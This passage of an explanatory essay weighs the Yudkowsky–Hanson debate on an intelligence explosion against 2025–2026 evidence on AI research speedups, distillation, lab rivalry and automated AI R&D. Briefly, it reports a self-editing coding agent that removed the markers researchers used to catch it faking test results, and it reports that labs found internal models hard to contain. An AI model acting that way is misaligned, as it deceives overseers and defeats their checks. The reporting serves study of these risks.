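The most recent estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* looks mainly at how much computing it takes to run AI systems, since this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can support. The computing needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell about 3.2-fold a year. Combined with three estimates of training efficiency, this gave an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, or one doubling about every nine months. Research staff grew at 0.86 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

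| Estimate | What it covers | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and co-authors | American economy | 0.32 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

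These figures don't show whether the true value is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the third takes 65 months at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and about five at the top. At the central estimate of 1.07, it takes 11 months, an acceleration that observers could easily miss.

Tadepalli also departs from the earlier models by separating efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the older equation, many weak researchers can equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This resembles Yudkowsky's remark about the four chimpanzees.

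In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn more tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but never learns the remaining tasks, the humans who do those tasks limit the pace of progress. If it learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to be spread across more work. Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and found that it was probably growing more than fast enough. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

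Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only combine uncertain published figures. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

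### Whether computing power holds research back

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips for experiments. They would usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. A large staff of AI researchers might choose its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, but otherwise most of the staff would be waiting for results.

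In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thought can replace computing in AI research. They used the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Above 1, the inputs replace each other easily. Below 1, a shortage of either limits output, and at 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like a car's body and its wheels.

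Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the firms had bought far more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers of 2.58, so a software-only explosion looked possible.

But the leading models had also grown, so an experiment at close to full size needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a firm could run, instead of measuring its raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is not meaningful in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is near zero, more researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. A software-only explosion could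 then happen only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that human researchers could set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too rough to show which of the two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. An error in the proportion matters only if the true proportion changed over time. In that case both results could be wrong, especially the second, which assumes that the number of full-size experiments a firm could run stayed constant.

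Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case in which extra researchers always help, but less than they would if computing grew too. Since they put computing at about two-thirds of research spending, they cut the effective return to researchers alone to a third of its value. Their figure for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their central estimates fall below 1. Only the top of the range for language models, 1.07, stays above 1. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model, so an estimate just above 1 from that model does not guarantee that feedback would sustain itself once AI researchers had to wait for chips.

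Ho and Whitfill thought further modelling would add little, and proposed experiments instead. For example, someone could randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. It would also help to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and the shortage of computing power matters much less.

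There is some evidence that part of the apparent progress in software depends on having ever more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that Hans Gundlach and co-authors found better algorithms had raised training efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An AI that found excellent new algorithms might therefore gain little from them if its stock of chips were fixed. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit very large computers simply because their computers were growing, and could look for other kinds if that growth stopped.

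The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so AI progress could speed up even if *r* for software alone is below 1. But this acceleration would depend on factories, electricity and investors, which in Yudkowsky's terms are the delayed neutrons. It would give the rest of the world more time to react than his main scenario allows.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Taking *r* to be about 1, they calculated that a one-point rise, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI sped up their work, and thought even this was probably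 too high.

That figure is an average over 16 points of progress since February 2025, during which reported productivity rose at most fourfold, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If all of the gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 19% a point over that stretch, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

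## Whether gains stay in one system or spread

Better AI could speed up AI research without putting anyone far ahead, as long as each advance soon reached everyone else. In early December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson each said whether he expected AI systems to share what they learned.

### The economy of AIs that Yudkowsky ruled out

In chapter 37 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky explains why he ruled out an economy of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and improve together. In this scenario, each AI has good common sense and can handle situations its programmers never foresaw, but only in its own field. Together, the AIs may be more capable than any person. Growth still looks like compound interest, but with a much shorter doubling time.

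One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that human skill at a single job comes from many specialised parts of the brain, each passing information to the next. He compared an AI that matched people at biology research and nothing else to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Deep Blue could beat people at chess in its own narrow way, but he thought that any system able to form new hypotheses or plan far ahead could also learn many other jobs.

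He also thought that AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Suppose two AIs each see an apple for the first time, form their own concept of it, and build further thoughts on that concept. Even if they run the same source code, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". They could start a common vocabulary by looking at the same apple, but they would need a language designed for the purpose. The problem would be much worse if their architectures differed.

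Yudkowsky said that an AI programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made piece of chess understanding to plug into a new program. He said it was easier to let the program learn everything again from examples, and that cheaper computing would make this easier still.

Design improvements faced the same barrier, because an AI could change its own code more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. A few general insights might be worth selling, but only to AIs that understood them. Such AIs could already do AI theory, and Yudkowsky expected the hard takeoff to have started by then. He therefore thought most improvements would stay in the system that made them. He allowed for exceptions among AIs designed from the start to share, and among superintelligences.

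Yudkowsky did not think people would be safe even if gains spread among many AIs. He argued that biological brains could not adopt the AIs' improvements, so humanity would be "like a country that no one can invest in". Hanson replied that the AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by attacking people.

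### Hanson's answer

Hanson answered the main argument on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins", chapter 44 of the book. He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then converges on what later seems the obvious design. For example, inventors once tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail. He said designs converge because firms learn what works as they build real products, and because customers prefer what other customers already use. Yudkowsky had judged AI by the projects he saw at conferences on general AI, but Hanson said visionaries always take incompatible approaches, while companies that sell software try much harder to match standards and share their sources.

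Hanson also thought that AI development would depend on sharing, because a mind, like a cell or a developed economy, needs a lot of good content as well as a good structure. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He expected groups that pooled their improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

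Yudkowsky suggested that a human baby was an example of raw data plus the right architecture. Hanson replied that a baby also has genes that prime it to look for certain patterns, and parents who direct its attention and tell it things. He thought an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", where content meant anything that helps a mind focus well. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need much less. He thought a few programmers could teach it at first, and that it could later learn from a large pool of electronic data.

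Later events could test whether the architectures of different AI projects would converge, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky wrote that if projects kept using incompatible architectures, improvements would "definitely stay put".

### One design, widely copied

AI architectures converged after 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network that can relate each part of an input directly to the others. Developers soon used it for language, images and speech, and nearly all leading general models are now based on it. An improvement to the transformer in one of these fields often helps in the others.

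Developers also reuse one another's trained models. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further for a particular job. Engineers can also train a small connecting part to join a language model to a separate network that already processes images. These reusable models are very close to the ready-made content that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008. Reuse saves a great deal of money because training a leading model has become so expensive, whereas Yudkowsky had expected cheap computing to make relearning easy.

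His apple example holds up better for separately trained models. Engineers can merge two models by averaging their weights, but this usually works only if both began as copies of the same model. Otherwise, weights in the same position can play different roles in the two networks. Engineers still have no routine way to move one fact from one language model to an unrelated one.

Developers get around this problem with distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The two networks can be quite different internally because both can use ordinary human language. English or Chinese was enough for many purposes, though Yudkowsky had thought that AIs would need a specially designed language to share knowledge.

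Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the models' scores on the AIME and MATH mathematics problems and the GPQA science test. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each piece of text.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
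|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its skill on GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%. Distillation can therefore make a model look better on one benchmark than it is in general. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the computing a developer needs by several times, but probably not by ten times.

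A company can distil another developer's model without that developer's consent. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, while about four billion are enough to distil R1.

Methods spread as well. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

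Hanson's forecast about sharing was much better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs able to trade improvements would already be able to start a foom, but he left out human engineers, who spread improvements by reading papers, changing jobs and rewriting ideas to fit different systems. AIs still do not buy skills from one another, so the trade he ruled out has not appeared in its literal form. Much of the spread comes from people copying methods and outputs that their owners would rather protect, which fits Hanson's idea of leaks better than his idea of shared standards.

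### General models and specialists

Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on specialisation. Companies built general models that write software, answer science questions, interpret images and work on mathematics, rather than separate AIs with the judgement of a biologist or a lawyer. AlphaFold 2 is a specialist that far outperforms people, but it is more like Deep Blue than a biologist because it cannot form a hypothesis or plan a research programme. Many products for a particular job, such as programming, are general models with extra training.

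This supports Yudkowsky's view of minds more than it weakens Hanson's view of markets. The detail about narrow experts came from Yudkowsky. The developers in Hanson's sketch share standards and content, and they could all be selling general models.

The way these models became general partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Developers train a fairly simple architecture on an enormous amount of text, with little knowledge built in by hand. This is close to what Hanson called fantasy, and very different from Cyc, the database of hand-entered facts that he admired. But the text contains much of the human heritage that he said an AI would have to inherit, and the models need far more of it than a few programmers could teach.

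### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading AI company has changed repeatedly. If gains stayed in one system, one company's lead should instead grow with each new model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. In Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026, first place passed between the same two companies four times from November 2025 to March 2026, often by less than the margin of error.

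Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes similar reversals in business. Google's models overtook OpenAI's, and by spring Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from companies. OpenAI's programming tools then quickly narrowed the gap. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long-term commitments to any model.

The table compares each company's best model, using scores Epoch AI published in May 2026. The last column converts the gap into time at 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score has risen since September 2024.

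| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159.4 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | 156.6 | 2.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 156.2 | 2.7 months |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 155.1 | 3.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | 6.6 months |

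The margins of error for the top four overlap heavily, so their order is uncertain. In December 2026, the strongest public models still come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

These small leads contradict the idea that one project is already pulling away, but they also fit poorly with the large community of developers that Hanson expected. A few companies share the lead, mainly because they have far more computing power than anyone else. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argues that copying and distillation probably cannot make up for such a difference, since laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments. Hanson had listed unequal resources among the things that favour a local takeoff, but so far they have produced a small leading group, which supports neither man's main forecast.

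Several organisations have also measured how far open-weight or Chinese models trail the leaders. They include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
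| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking skills (AISI) | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking skills (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI also assessed Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

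The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up once its score is not significantly lower than the older leader's. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

It is not clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average rose by a month, but AISI found that the lag in hacking skills, previously between 6 and 10 months, had shrunk. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that newer open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and autonomous tasks that had driven up Anthropic's revenue.

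All these lags are within the lead of a year or so that Hanson thought one team might have in the race to build emulations. So he was right about how AI has developed so far. But a lag of months matters more when progress is faster. At the present rate, four months of progress adds about 5 points on the index. If progress became twelve times as fast, four months would add 56 points, more than twice the difference between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5.

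For gains to keep spreading in a much faster takeoff, rivals would have to copy each other faster too. That may be difficult, because a rival that learned a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long that training might take.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

The published comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

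In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

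Secrecy could keep gains local even though AI systems now share a common design. A company that keeps a model private can use it for AI research while rivals cannot distil it. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Hanson had expected the leader in emulations to sell them early despite the risk of leaks. A company that kept its best model to itself for long would behave more like UberTool, the company he imagined.

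This is the best recent evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the locality dispute, but it is limited. Employees' impressions are less exact than benchmark scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If a laboratory used a model privately for six months before releasing it, a rival four months behind the public models would be ten months behind the laboratory's private ones. But Axios described two companies that use models privately in this way, and neither is known to be far ahead of the other.

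### Prices, adoption and world output

Older abilities spread to users very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, whereas the average rate would have produced a fall of about 47-fold.

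Open-weight models are better evidence that gains spread between developers than cheap AI is, because a monopolist could also cut its costs. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Companies can keep a new ability to themselves for months, but have found it much harder to do so for years.

World output has not doubled within a year or less, which was Hanson's economy-wide sign. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% growth for 2026, and at that rate output doubles in about 23 years.

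Adoption is much further along. More than a billion people use AI, and Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion a year. Fortune reported in November that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But $65 billion is only about 0.06% of the more than $110 trillion the world economy produces each year. Customers may gain much more than they pay, but even a twelvefold rise in one company's sales is too small to show up in world growth.

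The AI industry is growing very fast, but the wider economy is not. Both men's accounts allow for ordinary growth before a takeoff, so this neither refutes Hanson nor favors Yudkowsky. Hanson once estimated that the next growth mode would begin around 2075. Yudkowsky did not expect economic statistics or anything else to give reliable warning: "You can't count on warning, or time to react."

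## Whether AI research by AI has reached the stated thresholds

Yudkowsky expected strong self-improvement to begin once an AI could do AI theory, not just write code. His example was an AI able to rewrite a standard AI textbook. The distinction hardly mattered in 2008, because no program could do either. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and has settled famous open problems in mathematics, but people still choose most of the goals.

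### From code to theory

Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that the amount of code each engineer added per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

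Both figures count code, regardless of its purpose or who decided it was needed. A compiler writes all the machine instructions in the programs it translates without doing any research. Similarly, the 90% figure could reach 100% even if AI systems contributed no ideas to AI research.

A second measure comes closer to what Yudkowsky meant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI does to build the next version of itself. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the AI's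 part in it on Epoch AI's proposed scale, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

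The rise is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings would not change the overall trend much. But Claude was rating Claude, and a check by human raters would make the level more believable. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

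In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

The gap may be closing for smaller decisions. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's success rate as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so the test may overstate Claude's ability. Picking the next step in a project is also much easier than deciding which project is worth a year of work.

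AI has gone much further in mathematical theory. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discusses the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. An AI that can prove this can also find results that belong in a textbook on theoretical computer science.

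AI theory is harder to judge. A proof checker can confirm a theorem without any experiment, but testing an idea about training usually requires training a model. VP ≠ VNP was also an already stated problem, whereas much of the difficulty in AI research is finding a good question. If Yudkowsky's threshold means original theory at the level of leading researchers, the proofs come close to meeting it. If it means understanding why one's own design works and finding a better one, neither the proofs nor Anthropic's figures show that any system has reached it.

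### Programs that improve AI systems

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has improved the computing that its underlying model depends on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, some starting code, and an evaluator program that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results, then returns the best correct programs to the pool it draws on for the next round.

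*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two improvements AlphaEvolve made at Google. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster. Google DeepMind reported that this shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

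Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, an AI is speeding up the training of its successor, in a real but weak feedback loop. If software efficiency doubles every nine months, as in Tadepalli's estimate, a 1% gain equals about four days of ordinary progress. The faster routine also makes Gemini cheaper to train without making it any better at finding the next improvement, much like the compiler that Yudkowsky imagined running on its own code.

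People also do a lot of the work around each search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a safety project in which AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve explored designs much faster than people could have, but the researchers kept correcting the search. They first built an environment and ran a small search. They looked at why the winning designs did worse on data held back from the search, fixed the problem, ran a larger search, and then dealt with new shortages of computing power.

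The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is more like Eurisko because it edits itself. It is a coding agent, a language model surrounded by code that lets it read files, run programs and make changes. In each round it picks one of its earlier versions, looks at programming problems that version failed, changes the agent's code, and tests the result. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%.

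Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the original agent made all the changes. Gains tapered off sooner in that run, which suggests that the improved versions were better at improving the agent. Eurisko had shown this kind of feedback only on a tiny scale. The new agent also had one of the same faults as Eurisko. When the researchers tried to stop it from making up the output of tests it had never run, one version removed the markers they were using to detect this.

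But the language model at the centre of the agent never changed. It was a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense, like the human brain in the history of technology. The agent could give the model better tools and better ways of checking its work, but those gains must run out at some point if the model stays the same, and eighty rounds were too few to show where.

A larger collection of runs shows how gains can level off in systems like AlphaEvolve. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems, using five language models on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 rounds. In the usual pattern, which they called "jackpot-then-flat", a lucky change raised the score and most of the remaining effort went into branches that led nowhere. In a typical run, the best program was only six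 successive changes from the starting program in mathematics, and four in competitive programming.

About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Eurisko had written itself rules against repeating a mistake. One of the four modern systems also records lessons in ordinary language, yet the repetition appeared in nearly every run. Many of the gains were also less general than they looked. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming solutions on private tests, they found that two of the systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems.

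This resembles Eurisko's stall more closely than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. Most of these systems improve a program for one task without improving themselves, and some of the tasks may have had little room left for improvement. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a system that can leave an exhausted task and find a better one, and so far people have mostly chosen the new tasks.

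### Developers with and without AI

Yudkowsky proposed testing for feedback by changing chip engineers' tools and measuring how much faster or slower they worked. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run the closest test to this, using experienced open-source programmers instead. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

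In the first trial, in early 2025, skilled developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had believed that AI was making them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time with AI (range 15% less to 9% more).

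METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were dropping out of the study. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

Strong reluctance to give up a tool is some evidence that it helps, but the first trial showed that such feelings can mislead. METR concluded that its new data were only very weak evidence about the size of the gain. A trial that assigned whole projects and paid people enough to finish them would be more convincing but expensive.

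Faster coding may also add little to the finished product. In a hypothetical firm, AI might raise coding activity by 180% but software releases by only 30%. If releases depended on coding activity by a power law, the exponent would be about 0.25 (ln 1.3 / ln 2.8), and doubling coding activity would increase releases by only about 19%. In 2008, Jed Harris described the same kind of limit at Intel, where faster circuit design could not speed up experiments on manufacturing.

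People estimate larger gains from AI than METR's trials have measured. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much AI had changed the value of their work, since AI makes it tempting to build things that hardly matter. The median answers to three versions of that question were between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people answered tenfold or higher on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

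Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR (2026) found the survey very weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate AI's effect on Anthropic's researchers from how much code they produced. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest model, multiplying code output by *M* multiplies total research output by the square root of *M*, which is 2.83 when *M* is 8.

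The answer could depend on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other research work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa found that how well it does so makes almost no difference at eight times the code. Applying the same equations to Anthropic's later figure of 45 times gives a much less certain answer. In the table, an elasticity of substitution below 1 means extra code is a poor replacement for other work.

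| Elasticity between code and other work | Researchers' speedup at 8 times the code | Researchers' speedup at 45 times the code | Coding speedup per hour needed for 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | about 550 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | about 23 |

The last column is a reason to distrust the raw count, since hardly anyone would believe that an engineer now writes equally useful code 550 times as fast. More likely, much of the new code is longer than necessary or does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. The two figures for Anthropic also use different baselines, and one counts contributors while the other counts engineers, so the company's output may not really have grown more than fivefold between the second and third quarters.

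After allowing for less useful code, Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter was a speedup of about 2.5 times in researchers' labour alone. Research also needs computing power, and Kwa cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a 2.83-fold speedup in labour makes research as a whole only about 1.77 times as fast.

Yudkowsky's example of weak feedback was Intel, and his guess about it amounts to a speedup of about 6%. A gain of 77% is much larger, but hard to call "tremendous", his word for the effect of strong feedback.

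### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is making AI research faster, models should be improving faster. One common measure of improvement is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model can complete it half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. The Next Web reports that the horizon used to double every seven months and more recently doubled about every four, which raises yearly growth from roughly 3.3-fold to eightfold.

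Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures, including this one and its own capabilities index. It fitted several curves to the older data and checked which best predicted the results it had left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which people had designed. As late as February 2026, Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research. A single good idea about how to train models can therefore speed up progress on these measures without any self-improvement. Hanson's view allowed for one or two ideas of that size.

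The time horizon has also become harder to measure. METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. Part of the recent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact.

Combined figures can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the total revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total's growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's did.

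Better evidence came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They could use scores from unreleased models, which the public measures leave out.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which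 case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate.

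The main weakness of this evidence is that outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its conclusions and disclosed that the redactions mattered, which is much better than a company's own summary. But the public evidence is mainly one index, and most of the tasks behind it have clear answers.

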